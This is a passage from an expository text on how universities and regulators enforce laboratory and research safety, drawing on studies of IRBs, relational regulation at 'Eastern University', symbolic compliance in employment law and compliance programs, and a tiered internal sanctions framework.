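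Detailed rules can also draw attention away from the result that matters. American inspectors checked that a doctor had signed an order before staff tied a resident to a bed or chair. Compliance was very high, partly because homes could pay a doctor to sign whatever they asked. Yet in 1988 more than 41 percent of American residents were physically restrained. British inspectors did not check for signatures, but care managers there found restraint deeply disturbing, and Braithwaite estimated that as a result well under 10 percent of British residents were restrained.

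A university could not simply copy the Australian standards, because a professor can argue indefinitely about whether his laboratory is "reasonably safe". An inspector can settle whether it has an eyewash station by looking. Where the inspector is junior and the hazard is severe, a short list of specific requirements may serve her better than a broad standard, though the American example shows the danger of letting that list grow to 500.

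A committee that is firm about a requirement should also be polite about it. In *The Ethics Police?*, Klitzman (2011) reports that many IRB members told him they had little power because they were "merely following the regulations", while researchers thought the committees had a lot of power. Keith-Spiegel heard of an IRB that announced rejections on a form letter, with an X in a box marked "Disapproved". She recommends giving researchers a written explanation and a chance to address the committee, neither of which requires it to relax its standards. A committee that writes out its reasons may also find that it has no reason to reject the study.

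### Two studies, two answers

Koocher once wanted to ask seriously ill adolescents, with their permission, "Do you ever worry about dying?" A physician on the IRB said you can't ask children questions like that, and other members began to have doubts. Koocher pointed out that researchers elsewhere had asked hundreds of young people the same question without any reported ill effects. The IRB let him go ahead.

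By his account, the only one we have, this was the right decision. The objection rested on a gut reaction, and refusing the study would have protected participants from very little, because the likely harm was distress, which an interviewer could notice and then stop. Researchers had developed the question with healthy adolescents, so the committee still had reason to ask about it. It could reasonably have required that participants be free to skip the question and have someone to talk to afterwards.

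In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died after inhaling hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The study offered her no medical benefit, and the Food and Drug Administration had not approved the chemical for this use. Medical journals had reported lung damage and other risks from hexamethonium in the 1950s and 1960s. The protocol cited articles from online databases that went back only to the 1970s, and investigators later concluded that the scientist in charge had not searched the literature adequately.

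Suppose a committee requires a search of the older literature before anyone gives an unapproved chemical to a healthy person, and an experienced scientist with a good record asks to skip it. The search would take a tedious day or two in a library, and he thinks the risk is too low to justify it. But the search exists to check his assessment of the risk, so the committee cannot rely on that assessment when deciding whether to waive the rule. His good faith does not protect a volunteer's lungs from the chemical, and requiring the search afterwards would not undo any harm. The committee can explain this to him politely and find a librarian to help, but no volunteer should inhale the chemical until someone has read the old papers.

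## How university safety staff win compliance through working relationships

Most questions that reach a safety office concern things less dangerous than inhaling hexamethonium. A scientist is more likely to ask whether she can pour treated blood down the sink, and the answer may depend on the plumbing. Huising and Silbey traced how safety coordinators at Eastern University dealt with more than 30 such questions. They call the coordinators' approach relational regulation: keeping practice close to the rules by knowing and using the working relationships in an organization. The coordinators accepted that laboratories would never follow every rule all the time, and tried to keep deviations from them small.

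### The new coordinators

After the EPA's 1999 inspection, Eastern settled by consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. The EPA had found only environmental problems, but Eastern's administrators decided that the new management system should also cover health and safety. Responsibility for compliance moved from central-office specialists to scientists and their departments, with departmental coordinators to help.

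The coordinators lacked the specialists' training in radiation, biological hazards and chemicals. Biology's coordinator had been a hospital laboratory technician, and another had a master's degree in environmental studies. The specialists' written guidance was too vague to make up for this. For example, it called for appropriate storage of chemicals "when not in use" without defining appropriate storage or explaining whether a bottle left out for an hour was in use.

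The specialists had seen several management fads come and go, and expected to outlast this one. They helped write the manual and the checklists but shared little of what they knew. Some could not imagine a coordinator doing a specialist's job. Scientists kept asking the coordinators for advice, and a department administrator noticed that the coordinators lost standing every time they had no answer.

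A coordinator who hoped to keep the city from emptying another building asked a safety specialist how much of a corridor had to be clear. City rules required main corridors to be "free of obstruction", but inspectors could decide whether a particular object would hinder an evacuation or the fire department. Eastern's corridors held bicycles, freezers, centrifuges and even experiments in progress. The specialist could not give the coordinator a number because he judged each corridor separately, considering who used it, what they did there, the building and sometimes the city block.

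Bardach and Kagan's good inspector would work this way. But only someone with the specialist's experience could do it, so neither the coordinator nor the scientists could check a corridor themselves.

### What can go down the drain

Huising and Silbey divide relational regulation into four practices, and illustrate them with the question of which liquids scientists could pour down the sink.

The coordinators started by comparing their experiences, which Huising and Silbey call "narrating the gap" between the rules and what people did. A senior administrator had arranged weekly meetings for them, partly so they could complain about PIs in private. Within half an hour of the first meeting they were exchanging information instead, and they kept doing so for several years. When a researcher's question about drains came up, they found they had heard conflicting advice. A biosafety specialist had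 told one of them to sterilize anything from animals with bleach, but had also said that the blood of certain species could go down the drain and bleach could not. Another coordinator warned that this specialist knew biosafety but tended to forget about the EPA and the sewer rules.

The coordinators then asked anyone who might know, whatever their job ("inquiring without constraint"). One coordinator's spouse said that a 10 percent bleach solution was strong enough to decontaminate blood. Laboratories were soaking blood for anywhere from one to 30 minutes, and the coordinators settled on 20 after searching the web and going back to the specialists. They also had to find out whether the bleach could go down the drain, because a university training course had taught them that even coffee was technically too acidic for it.

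One coordinator had also noticed small sinks inside the fume hoods that scientists used for biological work. Some scientists were pouring chemical waste into them because they believed the liquid ran into a treatment system that would purify it. A coordinator called this a belief in "alchemy in the basement". One of the group, who knew someone in the facilities department, went to find out where the pipes led.

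The third practice, "integrating pluralistic accounts", meant combining the different accounts. The scientists turned out to be partly right. One old building had once had its own treatment facility. Several buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralized acid, and pipes from older buildings ran to these tanks. Over the next 40 years, renovators removed some tanks, disconnected some buildings, and put small tanks under the sinks of some laboratories. Even where a tank remained, biological material might interfere with it, and nobody was sure of its legal status.

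The specialists had taken the tanks into account when advising each laboratory, but they had not explained their reasons. When scientists moved to another building, they kept pouring the same liquids down the sink and taught younger colleagues to do so too. A scientist could therefore break the rules by following advice that had been correct in her last building. A warning letter might have stopped her, but it would not have revealed why other scientists were making the same mistake.

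Finally, the coordinators looked for a solution that people could use, which Huising and Silbey call "crafting pragmatic accommodations". They decided that the plumbing was too complicated to rely on and pressed for a single list. The result was a sticker above laboratory sinks across the university that listed 11 categories of substances allowed down the drain. Scientists had to bottle everything else for a waste contractor. The coordinators planned to make exceptions where local conditions allowed, such as in laboratories whose hoods had purifying drains.

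The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory. They also pointed out that the list would create unnecessary waste, since some laboratories would have to bottle liquids they could safely pour away. The coordinators agreed that the list was imperfect but expected it to raise overall compliance.

The list is too strict for some laboratories, which is the kind of overreach Bardach and Kagan complained about. But the specialists' tailored advice had stopped working when people moved, whereas a new student can read a sticker without knowing about the pipes or having met a safety officer. Huising and Silbey give no figures for the extra waste or for how much less prohibited liquid reached the sewer, so we cannot tell whether the reduction justified the extra waste.

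### Pressure, time and loose management

Huising and Silbey identify three conditions that they consider necessary for relational regulation, though not sufficient.

One is external pressure, since the coordinators knew that the EPA would come back to check. In the seventh year after the decree, the agency inspected again, declared Eastern compliant and lifted the decree. It acknowledged that laboratories did not follow every rule perfectly, but was satisfied that the university now had a way to discover lapses and respond to them.

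The coordinators also needed unscheduled time. Their job description's only fixed duties were a yearly meeting with the laboratories' safety representatives, inspections twice a year, and a monthly university-wide meeting. They could spend much of the rest of their time visiting laboratories, reading old records and talking to each other. A manager trying to save money might easily have cut these hours, because asking about limestone tanks does not look like inspection work.

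Lastly, the coordinators' managers left them alone. Huising and Silbey call this "macromanagement", the opposite of micromanagement. The coordinators were free to seek information from other universities, hospitals and government agencies, and openly argued with the leaders of the safety office.

The study covers one university that had all three conditions, so it cannot show that each is necessary. It does show that they are not sufficient, because some coordinators took little part in the group, a few took none, and new ones did not always join. Senior administrators praised the most active members as talented individuals and did not notice how much those members relied on each other. If a few of these members had left, the university might have lost the group without knowing it had existed.

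Eastern's money and commitment also helped. A university that wanted only to satisfy the EPA might not have paid for coordinators with so much free time.

The best evidence that the coordinators succeeded is that the EPA lifted the decree, which means an outside agency found the university's practices close enough to compliant. The decision doesn't show whether fewer people got hurt, and Eastern had so few accidents before the inspection that its record had little room to improve. Counting burns and needle injuries before and after the coordinators arrived would have been a better test, although a university that gets better at finding problems may also record more of them.

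### What safety specialists gain from menial work

Eastern's radiation staff already had the kind of relationships that the coordinators were building from scratch. Huising's *To Hive or to Hold?* compares them with the university's biosafety officers in the 71 laboratories that both groups oversaw. The two groups had similar qualifications and formal powers. The main difference was who did the menial jobs, which Huising calls "scut work", a term from hospitals.

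The radiation staff reviewed research plans and carried out inspections, but they also delivered containers, collected waste and calibrated Geiger counters themselves. The biosafety officers left most of the equivalent work to contractors, the facilities department and the laboratories. They preferred to keep up with the science and talk to principal investigators, and they wanted to relate to researchers as peers, though the researchers did not see them as peers.

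The radiation staff did menial work that brought them into the laboratories two or three times a month, where they learned things that weren't in any research plan. One of them, who had been at Eastern for 40 years, watched laboratories more closely when people looked tense, because researchers who were close to publishing made more mistakes. A biosafety officer, by contrast, misunderstood a student's question about how to dispose of a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, a common problem in laboratories, and gave the wrong answer.

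The radiation staff also did favors for researchers. When a demanding professor needed space during a renovation, they lent him their own laboratory and moved his refrigerators. In return, he gave them valuable information about the faculty. The most senior radiation staff member once climbed into a vent room to change dirty exhaust filters, because researchers would otherwise have had to wait several days for a contractor.

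Safety staff sometimes attached conditions to the favors they did for laboratories. At a meeting about moving several biology laboratories, the department spent 70 minutes learning that it would have to hire outside technicians for its chemical and biological materials. A radiation officer then explained in a few minutes that his group would pack and move the radioactive materials itself if the laboratories stopped using them two days beforehand. A faculty member thanked him after the meeting and was more welcoming when he visited.

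Frequent visits let the radiation staff correct people in private. When a staff member found a contaminated needle in the trash, the researcher blamed confusing training. He let her complain, left her a proper container and told her to sort out the needles herself. Within a week his group had retrained the whole laboratory, and managers never heard about it. A biosafety officer who found a six-pack of beer in a laboratory refrigerator during the holidays went straight to the PI.

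Both groups also told researchers to keep their laboratory doors closed, an unpopular rule. One researcher said people in her laboratory would have to get up about 40 times a day. The radiation staff sympathized but insisted. After one such conversation, an officer came back over the next two days, put his head around the door and waved. The biosafety officers raised the matter at annual inspections and did not know how much researchers disliked the rule. Eventually researchers complained to the coordinators, who asked which regulation required closed doors. The biosafety officers admitted that none did, and the university dropped their rule.

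Huising describes no such challenge to the radiation staff's version of the rule. The staff's good relationships with researchers may have protected it whether or not it was justified. That is a disadvantage if researchers stop questioning rules because they like the people who enforce them.

Huising recorded seven complaints about the radiation staff, who settled all seven in the laboratory. The biosafety officers settled only two of the 13 about them. The other 11 went to managers, who made the officers write down their procedures and transferred much of their oversight to the departments. Managers even put the radiation staff in charge of overseeing the disposal of biological needles and broken glass, and the staff negotiated more people and money for the work.

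One of those 11 complaints was about what could go down the drain. The sticker was therefore a success for the coordinators and a defeat for the biosafety officers, who lost some of their freedom to give each laboratory its own advice.

These numbers are small, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of menial work. The radiation staff were also in the laboratories far more often, which alone should make cooperation more worthwhile in Scholz's game. We would need a third group that visited just as often but only inspected to separate the two explanations. Researchers might well find such frequent inspections irritating, but Eastern had no such group to observe.

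The radiation staff's way of working also had drawbacks. Researchers called the staff a "nuisance" and worse, and the staff had to win over every new student and postdoc. Because they fixed problems on the spot, they often left no record, so a successor would not have known which laboratories kept making the same mistakes. There is also no evidence that their laboratories were safer. Eastern's records from before the new management system showed no difference between the two groups in accidents or failures. Huising's evidence is about how specialists keep their authority over researchers and their independence from managers.

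### Scientists who keep control of the rules

Evans and Silbey (2021), in *Co-Opting Regulation*, give safety staff a much smaller part. Evans spent 17 months observing a university laboratory of 41 people who studied cancer and blood diseases, which she and Silbey call Med Laboratory. The general safety inspection came once a year. The rest of the time, the scientists largely decided for themselves how to treat the regulations. Evans and Silbey sorted 33 recurring safety practices into four groups:

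| How the scientists treated the practice | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always followed it | 15 | Signing a log when using radioactive material |
| Used their own judgment | 6 | Wearing a lab coat |
| Developed it themselves where regulations gave no detail | 9 | Capping tubes quickly to limit toxic vapor |
| Followed it mainly for inspections | 3 | Clearing boxes from a corridor |

Regulations mainly protected people's bodies and the environment. The scientists also worried about ruining experiments and losing their colleagues' trust. They always followed the 15 practices that guarded against all four dangers, but they did not always follow the other 18. Some of the 15 were legal requirements, while others were the laboratory's own rules, such as seeing a designated colleague before working with a virus that could infect humans.

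Scientists in one laboratory ran a small enforcement pyramid themselves, using the log for radioactive material to hold each other to the rules. A postdoc found a radioactive spill in an oven he shared with colleagues, and nobody had signed the log. He emailed the whole laboratory, asked whoever was responsible to come and talk to him, and said that otherwise he would raise the matter at the next day's meeting. The culprit came forward and received a lecture and more training from the laboratory's senior scientist.

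Their judgment about lab coats is more worrying, given that the technician who died at UCLA was not wearing one. Experienced scientists wore coats only for work they considered especially hazardous, so people nearby took a coat as a warning to keep away. Newcomers who wore one all the time got sarcastic comments. A new doctoral student generally kept hers on because, she explained, she could not yet tell which precautions were excessive. The senior scientist made newcomers wear coats in the room where people grew cells, but the teasing encouraged them to take their coats off elsewhere, perhaps before they could recognize the dangers.

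Inspections reduced clutter only temporarily. Unlike Eastern's coordinators, Med Laboratory's manager had a numerical standard for corridors, because fire rules required a clear path 44 inches wide. The manager moved boxes before each inspection, but the clutter gradually returned afterwards. The senior scientist thought inspections every three or six months would make people tidy up more regularly.

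Evans and Silbey conclude that scientists took control of the regulations but generally kept to their substance. This only partly contradicts the Eastern studies, since Eastern's coordinators also depended on scientists' knowledge and cooperation. But it suggests that safety staff may see less than they think, even in a friendly laboratory. Med Laboratory's members often cleaned up spills without calling the safety office, because a call could stop everyone's work and make whoever caused the spill look incompetent.

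The pattern of four dangers may also be less informative than it looks, because Evans and Silbey relied partly on the scientists to say what each practice protected. People who always follow a rule may be more inclined to say it protects everything. Still, a safety officer could try explaining how a rule protects experiments. One postdoc said she sterilized her workspace more to protect her cells than herself.

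### Relational and responsive regulation

Huising and Silbey describe the coordinators' work as a form of responsive regulation because it took account of both scientists' needs and legal requirements. Ayres and Braithwaite used the term more narrowly, for an authority that adjusts how severely it responds. Eastern's coordinators studied how laboratories worked and mostly adjusted their advice.

Suppose a scientist pours acid into a sink that has no tank. An officer following the pyramid would explain the rule, warn her if she did it again, and eventually impose a sanction. A coordinator using relational regulation would ask where she had learned to do this, find out where the pipe goes, and check whether her neighbors do the same. If she kept pouring acid despite a sticker forbidding it, the coordinator would need some way to escalate, and Eastern had graded consequences for such cases.

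Relational regulation can make escalation more accurate. A confused scientist may look defiant to a stranger, but someone who knows the laboratory is more likely to recognize the confusion. The radiation staff also learned which researchers they had to threaten and which they could tease in front of their colleagues. However, capture can begin when an officer who has exchanged favors with a professor for years finds it hard to make a necessary threat.

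Eastern's two groups of specialists also offer a rough test of the benign big gun. Laboratories that broke the rules could lose access to radioactive or biological materials, and this threat should have made both groups' friendly persuasion more effective. Yet researchers took most of their complaints about the biosafety officers to the officers' superiors. The biosafety officers visited only once a year, so they had few friendly conversations that the threat could strengthen.

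## Compliance that exists only on paper

The EPA could read Eastern's manual, training records and charts of who was responsible for what, but it could not watch the daily work in the laboratories. A university with less interest in safety might produce similar documents and change nothing else. That would be symbolic compliance, in which policies, offices and records signal compliance without changing the conduct they are meant to govern.

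### How a policy becomes evidence

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea by studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work without clearly defining it. *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on her work, explains that employers had to work out for themselves what the law meant and how to measure compliance.

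An employer in that position wants visible evidence of compliance. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) traced personnel practices in 52 organizations and found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate. Organizations adopted formal procedures for treating employees fairly, although no law directly required these procedures.

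Over the next few decades, antidiscrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures became standard. Employers' lawyers recommended them to clients and then cited them in court. Judges, most of whom had led organizations and represented large ones, came to see these measures as signs of good faith. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, because the organizations subject to a law end up shaping what it means.

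*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It counted a judge as deferring to a policy or procedure if the judge treated it as evidence against discrimination without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. Deference became more common over time and was most likely when the employee had little clout and the judge had to rule on something nobody can observe directly, such as an employer's intent.

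In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same opinions to see who won. On average, judges deferred to 0.40 structures per opinion and examined 0.42, so they skipped the examination about half the time. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. Some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the grievance procedure afterwards. But the pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees, so this probably does not explain all of it.

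*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) shows how far courts can defer to an employer's policy. The employer's harassment policy told employees to complain first to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser, and did not protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do."

In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), the court examined the employer's policy more closely and ruled for the employee. The company said its anti-nepotism policy prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband also worked there. The court found that the company had often ignored the policy for men whose wives worked there, had not mentioned it to her until she filed a complaint, and could have promoted her without violating it.

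### Programs that reduce the penalty

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) that American law rewards companies for setting up such structures. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, which date from 1991, a court multiplies a base fine by a number between 0.05 and 4, depending on how blameworthy the organization was. An "effective" compliance program can reduce the fine by up to 60 percent. To qualify, a company needs, among other things, a written code, training, monitoring, a safe way to report violations, and a senior person in charge. The EPA adopted a similar policy for civil penalties.

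A company can have all of these whether or not anyone takes them seriously, and a court reviewing a violation cannot easily tell whether anyone did. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up a program as cover and keep breaking it. An honest company has to pay for much the same program, because any large organization will eventually have violations and the penalty is harsher for a company without a program.

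Courts rarely grant the reduction formally, and only two organizations received it between 1994 and 2001. Krawiec thinks this is because most of the companies sentenced were small and had no compliance programs, while large ones usually negotiated a settlement or plea in which their programs counted in their favor.

She also points out that vague rules leave gaps for companies, lawyers and consultants to fill, all of whom have their own interests. One insider called the guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991." The industry has grown a good deal since then, and Baer (2025), in *Reframing Compliance for a Polarized World*, cites an estimate of more than $30 billion for the corporate compliance services market. Baer thinks compliance programs have been worthwhile on the whole because they deter wrongdoing and quickly get information to people who can use it, though she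 acknowledges their value is hard to measure.

### Three explanations for the same gap

Suppose an inspector visits three laboratories. Each has a file of signed procedures for handling waste, and none of them follows the procedures exactly.

In one laboratory, the PI never intended to use the written procedures and had everyone sign them the day before the inspection only for show. In another, the PI wrote the procedures carefully and meant them to be used, but she never checked whether they were, and the students at the bench learned a different routine from each other. In the third, people found that the standard container leaked with one of their solvents, switched to a safer container and forgot to update the file. Their adaptation was reasonable, but it looks like a violation on paper.

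| Explanation | What would help | What could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate show | Surprise visits, and a penalty for the false record | Praise for the paperwork |
| Sincere effort that did not reach practice | Training at the bench, then a check on whether it worked | A penalty that teaches people to hide the problem |
| Reasonable adaptation | A new written procedure that matches the safer practice | An order to go back to the old container |

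An inspector who reads only the files cannot tell these laboratories apart. Even one who watches the work may mistake the adaptation for carelessness. Huising and Silbey found that outside parties expect a single, stable account of how an organization complies. A university that openly describes failed experiments and differences in practice between departments may therefore look worse than one with a tidy but inaccurate manual.

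### Why appearances matter to the pyramid

If an enforcer using the pyramid judges cooperation by the paperwork, she rewards people for producing paperwork.

Scholz's game gives a rough idea of how often the enforcer has to detect compliance that exists only on paper. In the earlier example, the regulated party received 5 for evading a lenient enforcer, 3 for complying and 1 for evading a strict one. Suppose a laboratory can evade while looking compliant, and the paperwork reduces its payoff by 1 per round. If the enforcer never notices, the laboratory receives 5 − 1 = 4 every round, which is more than the 3 it would receive for complying.

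Now let p be the share of rounds in which the enforcer is strict because she saw through the paperwork on her last visit. Over many rounds, the laboratory receives an average of

5(1 − p) + 1p − 1 = 4 − 4p.

This is less than 3 only if p is greater than 0.25, so she has to detect the faking more than one time in four. If having a program also reduces the penalty, so that the laboratory receives 2 when caught instead of 1, she has to detect it more than one time in three. The figures are only illustrative, but reducing the penalty for laboratories that have a program makes faking harder to deter. More frequent visits won't help much if the inspector reads the same file each time.

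Krawiec criticizes approaches that give regulated companies a say in how the law works in practice, including responsive regulation, but she does not claim that all of them must fail. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism is a partial answer to her criticism, since a union representative who works in the building may know that nobody has read the manual.

### Whether programs change conduct

The studies Krawiec reviewed offer little evidence that compliance programs prevent misconduct. More than 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies reported having an ethics code. But when Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, they could not give specific examples of a code changing what they did, and some had never consulted theirs.

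Krawiec found only three large studies of the fuller programs the sentencing guidelines recommend, and none showed a deterrent effect. In one, M. Cash Mathews compared the ethics codes of 485 corporations with the actions four federal agencies took against them from 1973 through 1980, and found little relationship. In the most recent, Marie McKendall and two colleagues followed companies' programs and OSHA violations over time. The programs made no difference to violations overall, but companies with more of the recommended features had more willful and repeat violations, the kind managers are most likely to know about.

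McKendall and her colleagues suspected that some companies were using their programs for show. An offense could also be the reason a company has a program, because authorities often require an offender to set one up as part of a settlement. All of this research is more than 20 years old, and companies may have learned to run better programs since.

In 2006 Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared measures that employers had taken to bring more women and minorities into management. According to Krieger and colleagues' summary of the results, companies made progress when they had concrete goals and someone held them accountable, as in agreements with a federal agency that set targets and timetables for hiring and promotion. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs did little and may have harmed minority groups. Many employers chose training, perhaps because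 it is easy to provide and document.

### Eastern's two audits

Before the official audit that would certify Eastern's compliance with the consent decree, the university's safety staff held a practice audit. Huising and Silbey report that the staff chose "bad actors" to interview, to see how badly they would do. The staff also hoped that interviewing these people then would make them less likely to turn up in the official sample.

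The head of radiation protection said he wanted a good audit result, but not one so good that the university would stop improving. He thought some colleagues wanted the same result because a poor showing might bring them more resources. So the people preparing the university for its audit had their own reasons to influence what the auditors found.

The official audit found full compliance, in the sense that Eastern had a well-designed system. It also found that many faculty members and some administrators did not know the system well. The university had spent years designing it through a committee that included faculty members. Safety staff had gone from office to office to register each principal investigator and had them sign a statement that they had read a list of responsibilities.

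Huising and Silbey considered the faculty's ignorance less important because the system could identify who was uninformed and respond. That works only if someone responds, and they conclude that at Eastern the people around the professors generally did. A student who needs a working eyewash station has little reason to care who gets it fixed. But after a serious accident, the university might have to rely on the signature of a professor who had never really accepted the responsibility.

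### Can a paper program become real?

The people an organization hires to run a program have reasons to want it to matter. Eastern's rules on the consequences of poor safety performance began as a short draft for the EPA that the committee had barely debated. Over five years and hundreds of hours of negotiation, they grew into a 12-page document.

At one point the attorney in charge edited the committee's text. Many of her changes were only grammatical, but the edits offended the members so much that they stopped participating for a long time. They believed she had removed subtleties they had worked out together, and they asked for complete minutes and officially recorded votes. By then, a group inside the university cared what the rules said and was willing to confront a senior official about them.

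A written policy can also help someone the organization treats badly. The court could compare how Mississippi Power & Light treated its employee with what the company's own policy said. This would have been harder if the company had never written one.

This may not happen often. The people who run a program may care more about its budget than its purpose, as the head of radiation protection suspected of his colleagues. Krieger and colleagues note that companies often create equal opportunity offices without giving them real authority to change discriminatory behavior. Eastern's administration wanted the system to work from the beginning, so its experience is not evidence that staff can make a program work when managers intended it only for show.

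### Telling substance from show

An outsider can assess a safety office, a review committee or an AI developer's safety framework by checking whether it ever changes decisions. She should ask staff for cases in which it changed, delayed or stopped work, and talk to the people who wanted to proceed. Minor corrections to paperwork do not count. If staff cannot name one case in several years, the oversight probably has little influence. However, a good office may settle most objections in conversation before anyone submits a plan, so she should look at early drafts as well as final decisions.

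The outsider should check whether anyone records bad findings and follows them up. A large organization with no bad findings is either very unusual or not looking for them. She should pick several findings, including some serious ones, and trace who heard about each, what they did and whether the problem came back. She should also choose the laboratories and interviewees herself, because Eastern's staff had tried to influence that choice.

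A laboratory may have dealt with a safety problem even if it has no record of doing so. At Eastern, the results of the safety representatives' weekly checks did not go into the university's data system, and staff could deal with minor incidents without writing anything down. Scientists preferred this because it protected their research from the consequences of small lapses. But an auditor reading the files could not have told whether a lapse had happened once or every week.

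An outsider can check whether outcomes improve. The number of people trained measures activity, and an organization can raise it by scheduling more training. Injuries, spills and the share of women in management are closer to what the rules are meant to change. Serious accidents are usually too rare to show a trend within a year or two, so the outsider may need to make unannounced visits, see who is wearing eye protection and ask students what they would do if a bottle broke. If a university introduces a program in some departments a year before others, she can compare injuries in the two groups during that year, provided both report them in the same way.

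## Sanctions inside the institution, from oral warning to suspended research

Eastern's consent decree with the EPA required the university to describe what could happen to people who did not follow its safety procedures. Huising and Silbey watched the university's planning committee spend years negotiating the resulting 12-page document, the Corrective Actions and Consequences Framework. It amounts to an enforcement pyramid that a research organization wrote for its own members.

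### Eastern's three levels

| Level | What counts | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An unintentional, isolated lapse that causes no harm and no immediate risk | A conversation or oral warning; help from the department's safety committee or coordinator; retraining or a new written procedure |
| Moderately serious | An unintentional failure that has recurred or spread to a limited extent, or a single incident that does no significant harm but poses a moderate immediate risk | An oral or written warning; review by peers; a supervisor's written plan; suspended work until the plan is ready or complete |
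| Very serious | A persistent or widespread failure, or a single incident that is intentional, does significant harm or poses a significant immediate risk | Peer review and a written plan; an explanation to a university-wide committee; limits on buying or using hazardous materials; loss of the laboratory's authorization; suspended research funds; closure; suspension or dismissal of the person involved |

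Intention greatly affects how serious an incident is. A chemist who forgets to label one waste bottle has caused a minor incident, but if she deliberately leaves it unlabeled, the incident is very serious, even if nobody gets hurt. Ayres and Braithwaite would have even an enforcer who suspects bad faith begin with persuasion. Eastern's framework still allows this, because its list for very serious incidents starts with a review and a written plan, and nobody has to go further.

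The framework also lets the university stop work at the middle level until the laboratory has a plan, so a halt can be an early precaution instead of a last resort.

### What the negotiators argued about

Four groups negotiated the framework: senior academics, the attorney in charge of the decree, the safety staff, and the faculty and laboratory managers. They hardly changed the definitions of the three levels, apart from replacing "event" with "incident". They spent most of their effort deciding how much judgment people could use in applying them.

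Some of the discussion was about how untidy a laboratory could be. One participant described a motor that had melted and dripped hot plastic inches from packing material that had seemed harmless until then. A professor replied that some students live with more clutter and warned against becoming "hygiene police".

The committee eventually agreed that no incident would carry a mandatory penalty. Each department's safety committee would decide how serious an incident was, considering the harm it did or could have done to people, the environment, the buildings and the university's reputation. It could also consider whether the act was deliberate, how often it had happened, and how much control the person had, which protects a PI who has waited months for the facilities department to repair a fume hood. Each department would build up its own "common law" of past decisions, and the central safety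 office would try to keep departments consistent.

The committee also argued about whether to record minor lapses. The scientists, who largely won the argument, feared that the system would automatically turn small mistakes into serious ones. One committee member objected that without records, five people could give the same person an oral warning about the same problem, and nobody would know it was a repeat offense.

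The lack of records makes it hard to escalate to the next level. A minor problem becomes moderately serious partly because it recurs, but a lapse that the safety representative saw every week could enter the records at most twice a year, at the formal inspections. The scientists had negotiated away much of the record of past lapses that tit-for-tat enforcement requires.

### How the framework buffers faculty

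The faculty committee where the facilities coordinator's "don't bother me" chain ended also decides how serious an incident is. Anyone who complains about a professor's laboratory is therefore asking that professor's colleagues to classify the problem.

Faculty members on the planning committee wanted the university-wide committee to concentrate on extreme cases and leave most matters to departments, as was already the custom. The head of radiation protection could recall only three incidents that had reached the highest level in more than 25 years. In the most recent, a scientist had intentionally broken rules and "foolishly put it in an email", and the president recommended dismissal. If the university had about 500 laboratories throughout that period, there was roughly one such case per 4,000 years of laboratory operation. This estimate relies on one man's recollection, and the number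 of laboratories probably changed, but cases clearly seldom reached the highest level.

A powerful sanction can work even if it is rarely used, as long as people believe it could be. But a professor who has never heard of a colleague losing a laboratory may reasonably doubt that it could happen to him. Scientists may also have learned the wrong lesson from the email story. Since intention moves an incident to the highest level, a scientist who means to break a rule has good reason not to say so in writing.

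Huising and Silbey conclude that Eastern tried to make faculty accountable but built a system that shields them from responsibility and consequences. The PI is formally responsible for the laboratory, but safety representatives, coordinators and central staff find most of the problems, talk to the laboratory workers and get things fixed, and few incidents are escalated. The attorney partly accepted this. She named one professor whom nobody was going to tell what to do, and said that the department would have to "pick up the slack", but she also insisted that the helpers must not relieve PIs of their duties.

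Huising and Silbey credit the people around the faculty with making laboratories safer, but leave open whether such a buffer provides an effective margin of safety in organizations generally. It probably works better for some hazards than others. A coordinator can replace a missing waste tag without the PI's help, but she can do little about crowding, which often occurs because a PI has won a large grant and hired more people than there are benches. Only the PI or someone senior to the PI can change that.

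Safety officers elsewhere describe similar limits. In 2012 Mary Cavanaugh, an industrial hygienist at Appalachian State University, asked an email list of safety officers how their universities disciplined faculty. She said the standard approach was to talk to the chair, then the dean, then the provost, and if that failed, to "pick another battle". In DCHAS's *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance*, a journal club discussion of Huising and Silbey's article among chemical safety practitioners, one participant doubted that more training would help. The participant thought many faculty already knew the requirements but chose short-term productivity.

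Chance (2012), replying to Cavanaugh in *Need Examples of Disciplinary Procedures/Enforcement Process for Faculty*, described a much stronger measure. His safety office at Texas A&M University at Qatar controlled the electronic door cards for research laboratories. If a laboratory broke the rules or was extremely unsafe, the office could lock out the PI and the whole group. Only the dean's office could let them back in, usually after the PI had provided new procedures, proof of retraining or a plan.

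The office had used this power a few times in three years, and Chance wrote that the laboratories concerned were now among its best performers. But Chance held this power himself, and laboratories caught at their worst would probably improve somewhat anyway. Still, unlike Eastern's coordinators, his office could stop work without first persuading the PI's colleagues.

### What the law lets committees do

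Review committees have a more formal version of this power, because investigators need their approval to work at all. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* authorizes an institutional review board (IRB) to suspend or end its approval of research that departs from the board's requirements or has been associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. The second ground allows a board to stop a drug trial after an unexplained death even if no one has broken a rule.

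Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, university officials may reject research that an IRB has approved, but they may not approve research that it has not. The Food and Drug Administration has the same provision for studies it regulates, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB Functions and Operations*. A provost who sympathizes with a prominent professor's complaint about an IRB therefore has no legal power to let the study go ahead.

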